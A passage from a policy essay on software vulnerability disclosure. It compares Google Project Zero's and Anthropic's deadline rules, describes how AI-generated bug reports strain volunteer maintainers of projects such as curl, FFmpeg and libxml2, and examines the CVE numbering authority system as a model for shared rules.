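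For 2020, Project Zero therefore tried waiting the full 90 days before publishing in every case. A vendor that fixed a flaw on day 20 would have 70 days to get the fix to users, which the team hoped would encourage vendors to work faster. It also stopped letting its researchers choose the publication date. Willis said the aim was a simple, consistent and fair policy, with no preferential treatment for any vendor, including Google.

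Willis (2021) reported that the trial did not significantly change how long vendors took to fix flaws, and vendors still worried that the team would publish details before most users had the patch. The team's next rule, "90+30", gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix. If they met that deadline, users had another 30 days to install it before the team published the details. For flaws that attackers were already using, vendors had seven days and could now ask for three more.

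This episode shows how well self-regulation can work. Google published a goal, tried a rule, admitted that the rule had failed and replaced it after about fifteen months, which few public regulators manage to do. But defenders had less of a voice, even though Willis acknowledged that later publication would make it harder for them to judge their risk, test a patch or write software to detect attacks. The team had asked for input from the vendors that received most of its reports, but Willis mentions no similar consultation with defenders.

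Willis also expected the deadlines to shrink, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but they stayed at 90 and 30 until November 2026. The shorter deadlines were a forecast, not a promise, but anyone who had planned around them could do nothing when Project Zero changed its mind.

### Announcing a flaw before the fix

In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing its reports of flaws within about a week of making them. It names the vendor, the product and the dates but keeps the technical details secret. Willis (2025) explained that a fix often passes through several companies. For example, a chip maker may repair its driver months before a phone maker sends the new version to users' phones. With an early announcement, the phone maker knows to expect a fix and can press for it. Google applied the same rule to Big Sleep, its AI vulnerability finder.

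Willis expected vendors with no downstream companies to object, because the announcements would bring them only unwelcome attention, but replied that such vendors now accounted for a minority of the team's reports. Schneier (2025), a well-known security writer, liked the extra pressure on vendors in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* but feared that announcements without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also repeated Microsoft's old point that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products.

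Open-source developers made the more practical objection that early notice of a flaw could help attackers find it. Their projects usually work in public, while a commercial vendor can prepare a fix in private. In *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a forum discussion of the new rule, a developer posting as woodruffw gave the example of libpng, a library that reads image files. Its main branch had changed 41 times in the previous three months, and at least 25 of those changes did not touch the code, so an attacker who knew a fix was coming would have had at most 16 to inspect. Another participant replied that an early warning lets users shield an exposed system before the fix arrives.

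Project Zero did not change the rule in response. One participant had predicted that pressure from embarrassed companies would end the trial, but the November 2026 policy keeps the announcements. Project Zero lists them publicly in *Reporting Transparency*, which contained 107 reports from 2026 on 3 November. Six had passed their deadlines without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. By this count, Google's product teams were doing worse than almost everyone else. Project Zero is itself part of Google, so its publication of these reports is strong evidence that the rule applies to Google too.

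### "Full X"

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a policy it calls "Full X", under which it publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has produced a fix. X is 90 for now. It falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The first stage is close to the 2020 trial that the team abandoned, but the reasons are new. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models help attackers find flaws faster and make several parties more likely to find the same one. They also let an attacker work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding details for 30 days after a fix may only create "a false sense of secrecy". The third reason is workload. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with a vendor over each one and has chosen a rule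 that software can apply.

To make that possible, the team abolished the 14-day grace period and stopped basing the publication date on whether it judged a flaw to be fixed. It still publishes earlier if the vendor asks or someone else has revealed the details, and after seven days if attackers are using the flaw.

| Vendor's fix | 2015–2019 | 2020 | 2021 to November 2026 | Now | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
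|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Around day 20 | Day 90 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 85 | Around day 85 | Day 90 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 100, with a grace period where available | After day 100 | Day 100 | Day 120 | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| None | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

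Before settling the policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They worried most that cutting the deadline immediately would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that a strict deadline would make vendors fix Project Zero's flaws before more serious ones reported by others, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

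The gradual timetable answers the first of these concerns and perhaps the last, but it does little about the second. Project Zero had already acknowledged in its FAQ that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, and its remedy was for more finders to set deadlines. Silvanovich similarly hopes that vendors will improve until they can fix everything quickly. Apple or Samsung may manage that, but it is a lot to expect of a project with two maintainers.

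Silvanovich calls the timetable "challenging but realistic". The team's list gives a rough idea of the challenge. By 3 November, vendors had resolved 57 of the reports from 2026, 36 of them within 60 days and only 19 within 30. At that speed, Project Zero would publish more than a third of such flaws before they were fixed under the 60-day rule, and two-thirds under the 30-day rule. These vendors had a 90-day deadline, so a shorter one should make some of them faster. People disagree about whether publishing a flaw before it is fixed protects users.

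### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Three days after Google's announcement, Anthropic said it would also cut its disclosure deadlines, to 30 days for critical and high flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. This gave maintainers 46 days' notice, while Project Zero is phasing in the same reduction for serious flaws over almost fourteen months. Anthropic gave similar reasons, but added that models can also help write fixes, and promised to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible.

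The 30-day figure came partly from outside the AI companies. Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list, in *Re*, that GNOME, the project behind a widely used Linux desktop, had cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 in July. But GNOME was setting a deadline for its own work.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of severity | None | 30 days for critical and high flaws, 45 for others |
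| When a fix comes early | Details still appear on the set day | Publication follows the fix, with full technical details generally 30 days later |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions to prevent harm on a very large scale | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress; longer by agreement for hard cases |
| Flaws that attackers are using | 7 days | 7 days, with up to 7 more on request |
| Consultation described | Vendors that receive the most reports | None |
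| Record of exceptions | Public list | Explanation "as appropriate" |
| Flaws in the finder's own products | Same deadline | Not covered |

The two companies looked at much the same technology in the same week and disagreed about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich rejects using severity to set deadlines because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, not the chance that an attacker will find it. Anthropic gives the more dangerous flaws less time, which makes sense if the aim is to limit the total harm, since each extra day of exposure to them does more harm. The disagreement comes partly from the companies' different workloads. Project Zero reports only flaws with a substantial impact, so it has little need to sort them by severity, while Anthropic also reports minor ones.

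Project Zero and Anthropic disagree more directly about the period after a fix. Project Zero now thinks that withholding technical details has little value, because attackers can reconstruct them from the patch. Anthropic has cut its waiting period from 45 days to 30 but still considers it useful. At least one of them is probably wrong, but self-regulation has no procedure for finding out which, so each applies its own view to the flaws it finds.

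Google has the better record on consultation. It consulted the vendors most affected, published their concerns and explained how it had responded. Anthropic recognised in its announcement that shorter windows could put more pressure on maintainers, but did not mention consulting them about the change. It may have consulted some privately. It has also promised to agree a pace with individual projects before sending them a large batch of reports, which gives them a say in how it applies the rule but not in the rule itself.

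The policies differ most in how much discretion they allow. Project Zero has spent a decade removing discretion from its policy, while Anthropic retains a lot of it. Anthropic "may deviate" from its deadlines for reasons not limited to those it lists, and the sentence that sets the deadlines allows for any "compelling security-related reason". Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. If a finding affects many projects, it aims to warn them all before publishing.

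There is a good case for this flexibility. Project Zero deals mainly with companies that employ security teams, while Anthropic sends many of its reports to volunteers. A rule that treats Apple and an unpaid maintainer exactly alike is consistent but not necessarily fair. Even Google's fixed deadlines have angered volunteers, including the developers of the video library FFmpeg.

The drawback became visible as soon as maintainers began to miss Anthropic's deadlines. The company gave them 30 extra days on overdue reports of serious flaws, more than twice the usual extension, and did not say how many flaws were involved. As Zorz observes, these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. By contrast, Google refused Microsoft a two-day extension in 2015. Anthropic's choice may well have been kinder to users, but maintainers now have reason to expect deadlines to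 move, which weakens the main advantage of announcing them.

### What reputation corrected

Criticism changed Project Zero's rule. Microsoft objected in January 2015, and the grace period followed in February. Vendors complained about unpredictable decisions and hurried publication, and the team altered the rule in 2020 and again in 2021. In 2026 vendors warned against a sudden cut and got a gradual one. In Bovens's terms, Google explained its conduct, others judged it, and Google faced bad publicity as a consequence. The arrangement also does well on his test of whether the actor learns from its mistakes.

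Other finders' approval is harder to interpret. Google invited researchers in 2015 to copy its policy word for word, and by 2019 the deadline had gone from controversial to normal, according to journalism quoted in *About Project Zero* (2019). Google had called the deadline "middle-of-the-road", between the 45 days of the coordination centre CERT and the 120 days of the bug-buying programme ZDI. The rule's spread suggests that many people thought it reasonable, but it also made one company's figure the standard for judging everyone else, and peers who have adopted a company's rule are poorly placed to criticise it.

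The successful critics were mostly large vendors with many flaws at stake and direct access to the Project Zero team. When Microsoft complained, the trade press reported its complaints within days. A volunteer who maintains a compression library in the evenings has no such audience, and users usually do not know that a decision about them has been made. Project Zero's record therefore gives good reason to expect that concern for its reputation will lead an AI company to correct mistakes that hurt Apple or Microsoft, but much less reason to expect the same for the hundreds of small projects that receive Anthropic's reports.

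### What it left to Google

Google still writes the rule. The grace period was the clearest concession its critics had won, and vendors had used it for 238 flaws by July 2025. Google withdrew it sixteen months later in a blog post. Google had reasons and had consulted the largest recipients of its reports, but none of them could have stopped it. A concession that the rule-maker can withdraw is weak protection, and Anthropic's promises to small projects are weak for the same reason.

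Google also judges the exceptions and, above all, chooses the targets. Project Zero has detailed rules for what happens after it reports a flaw and almost none for where it looks. Of its 107 listed reports from 2026, 44 went to Apple and 14 concerned Google's own products. Forty of the Apple reports concern code that handles images, so the team may have found a productive line of research, and the count doesn't prove that Google is targeting a competitor. But an even-handed deadline cannot resolve Schneier's objection, because a company could treat every vendor identically after finding a flaw and still spend most of its effort looking for flaws in its rivals' products.

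Lee Barney, a security consultant quoted in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, welcomed Google's use of its "soft power" in 2025 but thought that lasting change would need stronger regulation. AI companies could make some progress without it. OpenAI has no deadlines that outsiders could hold it to, so it could start by setting some. Anthropic could publish a list of its deadline extensions, as Google does, and apply the same deadlines to flaws in its own products as to everyone else's. Google's overdue Pixel reports are embarrassing for the company, but they also give other vendors their best reason to believe that Project Zero will enforce its stated rules.

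## The case for maintainers' consent and paid repair

Volunteer maintainers do much of the work that follows a report, but they have had little influence on the disclosure rules that Google and Anthropic write. Many argue that the people who have to repair a flaw should control how fast reports arrive and which come first, and that a company that creates work for volunteers should supply the fix or pay for it.

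An AI company can search a library overnight, paying only for computing time, but a maintainer may need hours or days to check each report and repair the flaw. Maintainers also usually know better than the finder which functions real programs call and which other repairs are more urgent. If they control the queue of reports, they will probably spend more of their limited time on flaws that could hurt someone. A company that had to supply a fix for every flaw it reported might also think harder about which ones were worth reporting.

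### A flaw in a 1995 video game

FFmpeg is a collection of code for playing and converting video. Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use it, and volunteers write almost all of it. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, an old video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995.

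FFmpeg's developers fixed the bug and then complained in public. They called the report "CVE slop", using slang for worthless AI output, and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI over "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix the bugs. They wanted patches or funding to come with the reports. Jacobs adds in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* that they objected to a constant stream of minor automated reports that arrived with the same urgency as critical ones. Mark Atwood, an open-source policy expert, had urged Amazon's cloud business and other large users to stop treating FFmpeg like a commercial supplier when many of them gave it no money.

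Google's defenders replied that the flaw was in FFmpeg whether or not anyone reported it. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, argued that publishing information about flaws serves the public even if it adds to maintainers' work for a while. The flaw could also affect people who don't play old games, because FFmpeg can recognise a video format from a file's contents, so a malicious file could reach the old decoder in any program that includes that decoder.

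That is a good answer to anyone who thinks Google should have kept quiet, but not to the demand for a patch. Google employs plenty of engineers who could have written one, and its own products depend on FFmpeg. "Slop" was an unfair word for a correct report of a flaw rated medium severity. The developers' better complaint was that Google had chosen a task for them and left them to do it.

### The maintainer who stopped keeping secrets

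libxml2 reads XML, a common format for structured data, and nearly every operating system and browser contains it. Its maintainer, Nick Wellnhofer, was unpaid. In mid-2025 he announced that he would no longer accept embargoes, which are agreements to keep a flaw secret until a set date. He would treat security reports like any other bug reports, which meant making them public at once and fixing them when he had time. Later that year he stepped down. Jacobs reports that the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay decided the matter.

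All this happened before AI companies began reporting flaws by the thousand. Finders have a selfish reason to care about maintainers' workload, because a report achieves little if the person who would have acted on it has resigned.

### curl's two tests

The best evidence of what it is like to receive AI vulnerability reports comes from Daniel Stenberg, who has spent almost thirty years leading curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. He estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations.

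In spring 2026, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, and the foundation's security fund, Alpha-Omega. Stenberg signed a contract but never got access, so someone who already had it scanned curl for him. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the result. The scan report of 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

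Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". But curl was a hard test, because other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledged that the early tools had easier bugs to find and that Mythos might do much better on other code.

Stenberg was far more positive about AI scanning in general, which he considers significantly better at finding security flaws than any older kind of code analysis. AI tools can detect when code does not do what its comment describes. They can check code written for machines that the curl team cannot test on, and can draw on information about internet protocols and the quirks of other libraries. Their reports explain flaws well and often propose a fix, though usually an incomplete one. The Mythos report also described about twenty bugs that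 it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg thinks projects that don't use such tools are leaving their flaws for attackers to find.

The second test was OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for unreviewed reports. curl applied to join at the end of October. Early on 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one medium and the rest low. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he entered them in curl's public issue tracker over several days to soften the effect on his colleagues, who then judged every one.

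| curl's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities received | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities, all of low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Other bugs reported separately | About 20 | 23, not yet analysed |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards. Its proposed change would have created the vulnerability that it warned about.

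An earlier count made the scanner look better. On 9 November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 34 published reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl had rejected 19 of them as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. By the time curl had given a first verdict on all 45 reports, it had rejected 40.

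curl's rejections only partly support VulnCheck's doubts about the share of Anthropic's findings that outside firms confirm as real, which stood at 94.2 per cent in November. Claude was right that something needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91 per cent), which is close to the firms' figure, but only 5 (11 per cent) were vulnerabilities. The other 36 were ordinary bugs. They made up 80 per cent of these reports, compared with about 43 per cent of those curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. curl had also become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified a year earlier.

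Treating a flaw as a vulnerability rather than an ordinary bug makes more work. The project has to assess its severity, request a CVE record, write an advisory and work out which versions it affects, and users have to decide whether to update. Many of OSS Scanner's findings were problems no user had ever run into. Stenberg also complains that AI reports are much too long, even when the flaw is simple.

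### A month without reports

The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says maintainers and companies are close to the limit of their capacity, and cites Stenberg's estimate that security reports to curl had doubled in a year. Stenberg writes that invented or nonsensical AI reports had practically stopped by spring 2026, but that the "high volume, high quality" reports that replaced them were harder to deal with. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 188 published from the start of the project up to May 2026.

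curl's maintainers responded by taking control of the queue. They accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July. Stenberg (2026), whose posts from that autumn include *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. Within days the maintainers felt relieved, and they went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. Several other projects took breaks too.

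curl kept serving customers who pay for support, and Stenberg had thought that the pause might persuade other companies to sign up. None did. He took this as a sign that commercial users were not worried, but it is also what one would expect if each company was waiting for another to pay. He did not know whether the pause had given attackers an advantage, though he said it would surprise him.

On 26 October curl went further and began taking reports of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker. Only high and critical flaws now stay private until the team has fixed them. Stenberg writes of the decision, "We aim to not drown," and hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes. He concedes that attackers get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws.

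Both he and Wellnhofer used their control to shorten the period of secrecy. Keeping secrets is work that some maintainers would rather give up, so maintainers with more say may not ask for longer deadlines, contrary to a common assumption. curl's policy is also hard to reconcile with the confidentiality clause in OSS Scanner's terms of use, because curl published all 45 reports before repairing the flaws.

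### What Anthropic promises maintainers

In May, Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It acknowledged that even at its "relatively slow pace" it was adding to the strain on an overloaded system. Its disclosure policy offers maintainers help with pacing, patches and disagreements about severity.

Anthropic's most firmly worded promise is to seek an agreed pace before sending a large batch. This commits it to trying, but not to waiting for an agreement, and flaws that attackers are already using are exempt. Anthropic includes a candidate patch if it has the source code and its tools produce one, labels where the patch came from and offers to help make it fit for release. It promises only to "generally" defer to maintainers on severity.

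Maintainers cannot enforce any of these promises. Anthropic wrote the policy alone, calls its contents "operating principles" and can change them. The policy names no outside body to hear complaints. A maintainer who receives fifty reports without warning can object publicly, and Anthropic may well care about the embarrassment, but a small project will struggle to get anyone's attention. OSS Scanner does have terms that both sides accept, but the obligations Cornelißen describes fall mostly on the maintainer.

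Pacing matters more as deadlines get shorter. A serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, so a project that could repair only one at a time would finish two before Anthropic's new 30-day deadline. If it had received ten on the same day, it would miss the deadline for the other eight. Some projects can work on several at once, but this is why a volunteer may care more about how many deadlines overlap than about how long each one is.

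Anthropic could strengthen the promise with little effort by letting maintainers cap the number of open reports when they join OSS Scanner, and by publishing how often it exceeds an agreed pace outside OSS Scanner.

### Fixes as a form of payment

wolfSSL, which had a suggested fix from Anthropic, repaired its certificate flaw in a day, but a proposed fix does not remove the maintainer's work. In curl's November batch, Stenberg found some of the patches almost exactly right, while more often someone had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When he published his account, eleven of the bugs were still waiting.

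A maintainer who accepts a patch has to support it for years, so somebody has to understand it first. Patches are most useful when a person who knows the project has already tested them. OpenAI claims to offer something like this through Patch the Planet, a programme in which experts help maintainers check reported flaws and get fixes accepted.

Some evidence suggests that paid staff speed up repairs. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In the three weeks to that date, companies using its commercial product Claude Security had fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process. The two groups of flaws may have differed in difficulty and severity, so the figures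 don't measure the effect of pay. They do suggest that a model can help people fix flaws quickly when they have the time and authority to do so.

### How much money there is

AI companies have started to pay, mostly through intermediaries.

| Support announced in 2026 | Value | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | $12.5 million | Money | Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, which manage it |
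| Anthropic's donations under Project Glasswing | $4 million | Money | Open-source security organisations |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits for using Claude | Organisations that help maintainers |

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the joint grants in March, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the other two. The two cash sums may overlap.

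Anthropic's $4 million in donations comes to about $790 for each of the 5,087 reports on its November dashboard, or just under $6,000 for each of the 680 projects. If a typical report took a maintainer one day, $790 would be reasonable pay in much of the world. Some reports take an hour and others take weeks, and nobody has published an average, so this is only a rough guide. The total is at least not absurdly small for the work that Anthropic's own reports create.

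But the money goes to organisations, which spend it on many kinds of security work and also have to handle reports from every other finder. An independent project may receive none of it. Stenberg notes that curl, for example, is not a legal entity and belongs to no foundation. It relies on sponsors, donations and paid support. A maintainer of a smaller library may have no sponsors and no time to apply for a grant.

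Credits are worth less than their face value to a volunteer maintainer, who can use them to have Claude sort reports or draft patches but not to take a day off from another job. They also cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash, assuming it charges more for Claude than it spends on computing. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants for patching, automating the process and methods that prevent whole classes of attack. These aims are sensible, but the grants are unlikely to help a two-person project this winter.

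One real advantage of intermediaries is that they can put paid people between the model and the volunteer. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, received Mythos scans of two of them from people at Alpha-Omega. In *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, the foundation's staff call the results specific and well reasoned, and say the question changed from whether to use such scans to how to use them well. A donation from Anthropic then helped the foundation start its own scanning. A foundation's own team can compare findings and discard duplicates before any volunteer sees them.

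Akrites could do the same for projects outside a large foundation. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies. Akrites members contribute engineers and money to a shared response team, and Alpha-Omega provides seed funding. The team is meant to give maintainers a single contact instead of a flood of duplicate reports, and to send fixes back to each project "on maintainers' terms". FFmpeg's developers asked for something close to this, although the companies designed it.

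### Who should pay

Charging finders for every report would be a mistake because it would penalise those who help. Companies could avoid the charge by not reporting what they found, independent researchers could not afford it, and criminals would ignore it.

It makes more sense to ask for money from companies that use the software heavily or report flaws in bulk. Google does both with FFmpeg. Unlike a student who stumbles on one flaw, a company that reports hundreds can plan for the repair work, so it is reasonable to expect the company to provide engineers to help.

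Money will not satisfy every maintainer. Many began their projects for pleasure, and a grant to process security reports would turn a hobby into a job they never wanted. In July, curl's team enjoyed the freedom to work on something else. Maintainers like them may prefer receiving fewer trivial reports to being paid to read them.

### What users could lose

Users also bear the risk of a flaw, and a right to refuse reports would affect them without their knowledge. Anthropic's most valuable report to curl shows the danger. On 15 September, about six weeks before curl applied to join OSS Scanner, Anthropic researcher Luna Tong used the new service to find a memory error in curl. The error could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. The attack would have been very difficult, but curl rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only two others since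 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. Stenberg announced that the release would also fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

If finders had needed curl's permission to search its code, Tong might never have reported this flaw. If Tong had found it on 1 July, the report might have gone unread for a month while attackers remained free to look for the same flaw. curl's team is unusually capable and came back in August as promised, but users of a project whose maintainer has lost interest could wait for years without knowing that anything was wrong.

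Refusing one company's reports would not protect a maintainer for long either. Stenberg expected that other people with good models would have found and reported many of OSS Scanner's 45 findings if Anthropic had not. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. If Anthropic halved its pace, the maintainers of a popular project might hardly notice.

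Maintainers therefore have a weak claim to decide whether anyone may search their code, since attackers will search it anyway. They have a much stronger claim to control how minor flaws are handled. Nearly all of curl's November findings were minor, and taking some months to fix a bug that nobody has encountered does little harm. For high and critical flaws, users' interest in a repair or a warning should count for more than the maintainer's convenience, and an agreed pace should not allow indefinite delay.

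The hardest case is a maintainer who doesn't reply, because they may be ill, overloaded, opposed to AI reports or gone for good. Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and release fixes for critical software that has no active maintainer. On a public mailing list, Eli Schwartz mentioned hearing that it would also step in when projects did not fix flaws "fast enough". In a reply that Coopersmith quotes, David Wheeler pointed Schwartz to the official announcement, which limits the role to abandoned software. That limit protects working maintainers from a takeover by large companies, but it leaves out projects whose active maintainers cannot keep up.

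Open-source licences let anyone publish a corrected version of the software without the maintainer's permission. If a deadline is about to pass with no fix, the finder can therefore release a tested patch along with the warning. The maintainer can still reject the patch, but distributors such as Debian can apply it for their own users. Anthropic's policy does not promise a tested patch on the day of publication.

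## The case for shared rules, and the precedent of the CVE numbering authorities

When Anthropic and an overloaded maintainer disagree about a deadline, Anthropic decides. If maintainers had a veto, they would decide instead, and users would still have no say. One alternative is to give a common body authority over both and have it apply the same rules to every finder.

Private bodies already hold a good deal of public power, and people mostly accept this when four conditions are met: someone else sets the limits of the body's authority in writing, the body follows the same rules as its peers, it answers to someone who can overturn its decisions, and it risks losing the role if it keeps breaking the rules. Organisations can agree to these conditions among themselves without waiting for a legislature, which helps when the finder is in California, the maintainer is in Germany and the users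 are around the world. A common body would also make Grant and Keohane's delegation model easier to apply to private finders, because someone would have entrusted them with their power and could take it back.

The CVE Program has worked on roughly these lines for years. It runs the catalogue in which wolfSSL's certificate flaw became CVE-2026-5194.

### From one list to 530 numbering authorities

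In the 1990s, makers of security tools each named flaws differently. A bank that ran two scanners could not easily tell whether they had found two flaws or the same flaw twice. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started a common list in 1999 and at first wrote most of the entries itself. When the work outgrew its staff, MITRE shared it with CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope. Ten years ago there were roughly two dozen CNAs. By August 2026 there were more than 530, including software companies, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

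CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is the programme's only federal sponsor, and MITRE runs it under contract. Each CNA belongs to a group overseen by an organisation called a Root, which helps new members join and checks the quality of the group's records. CISA and MITRE are the top-level Roots. A Board approves the rules and has the final say on which CNAs stay in the programme.

The January minutes of the CVE Board (2026) list members from Cisco, Black Duck, CISA and MITRE, a CNA liaison from F5, and a few independent researchers. Other minutes also list members from Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Broadcom. These people know the subject well, but many work for companies that sell software or security, and an unpaid maintainer of a single library would find few peers among them.

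### The rules a numbering authority accepts

A new CNA has to define its scope, meaning the vulnerabilities it will number. Its Root approves the definition, MITRE reviews it as the programme's secretariat, and the programme publishes it. Software suppliers usually claim their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a research organisation should claim the flaws it discovers only where no other CNA has a more specific scope.

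The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier (the "right of first refusal"). If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines or does not reply within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has up to 72 hours to get another CNA to assign the identifier. If a flaw is still private, a supplier that admits the flaw but does not want to assign an identifier cannot stop a finder with suitable scope from assigning one, but a supplier that denies the flaw can make the finder go through the dispute procedure.

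The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or conditions that let someone break its security policy. Other CNAs should normally agree when a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, but no matching rule applies when the supplier decides that none does. A CNA that still cannot decide after an honest effort should assign an identifier. The rules therefore favour assigning identifiers, which suits a catalogue but may burden the people who have to read the extra entries.

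Anyone may dispute a decision. Under the CVE Program's (2022) original procedure, which it has since revised, a dispute starts with the CNA responsible for the record and moves up through the Roots. A contested record carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation. If a CNA refuses to number a flaw within its scope and a dispute over that refusal proves valid, MITRE, as the CNA of last resort, can number the flaw itself. Most disputes over MITRE's own assignments come after it has published the record.

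A CNA can also lose its status for serious or repeated breaches. Its Root must review the breaches and tell the CNA what it has done wrong. The Board then decides whether to revoke its status, so enforcement depends heavily on how willing Board members are to punish a peer.

The procedure for changing the rules is stricter than any Google or Anthropic has imposed on itself. The Board must give notice, invite comments, consider the effect on participants and document its decision. It cannot apply a change to existing records. Only the Board can grant exceptions, and the secretariat must record them. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to invite comments before it shortened its disclosure windows in November.

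### How curl and Linux use the power to name

curl and the Linux kernel both became CNAs in early 2024. curl had a grievance. The year before, somebody had obtained an identifier for an old curl bug without telling the project. The bug affected how long curl waited before retrying a download, yet the US government's vulnerability database first rated it 9.8 out of 10. curl asked MITRE to withdraw the record, but MITRE only marked it as disputed.

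curl now has the first right to number flaws in its own code. In *Inside a CVE dispute*, Stenberg explains that this lets the project avoid bogus records from outsiders, and describes an outside party contesting its refusal to number one issue. The refusals can matter a lot. When curl accepted only five of Anthropic's 45 findings as vulnerabilities in November, it also decided that the other 40 would get no CVE record unless somebody successfully disputed the decision.

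The kernel's developers lean the other way. They argue that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, because the kernel controls the whole machine and they cannot know how each user runs it. They assign identifiers to thousands of bug fixes a year, usually without a severity score, and have become one of the catalogue's biggest contributors.

Critics say this is far too many. A company whose auditors expect it to assess every CVE record has to review a steady flow of kernel entries, many of them about drivers it does not use, and may overlook the serious ones. The developers reply that users should install every stable update rather than pick out individual fixes. That is good advice for someone with a laptop, but much harder to follow for the operator of a hospital scanner that must be retested after each change.

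Both sides can cite the CNA rules. CNAs should not treat a bug as a vulnerability if it has no effect on security, but they should assign an identifier when they remain unsure. The rules also recommend numbering flaws whether or not a fix exists, but the kernel's developers normally wait for the fix. All of these provisions use "should" rather than "must", so curl and the kernel can apply nearly opposite standards and both remain in good standing. The programme gave maintainers control over assigning identifiers but did much less to make their decisions consistent.

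Smaller projects may not be able to use this control. A CNA has to answer requests promptly, keep its contacts up to date and publish a record within 72 hours of disclosing an identifier it assigned. At a CVE Program forum in July (CVE Program, 2026), the researcher Jessy Ayala said that processes designed for organisations with security teams can be difficult for volunteers. The maintainers with the least time to deal with AI companies are therefore among the least likely to become CNAs.

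### Dependence on one contract

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government funding for the CVE programme was about to expire. CISA extended the contract within hours, reportedly for 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. A CISA official later blamed a broad internal contracting review for the delay and said operations had continued without disruption. The survival of a programme with hundreds of members around the world had depended on one agency extending a contract.

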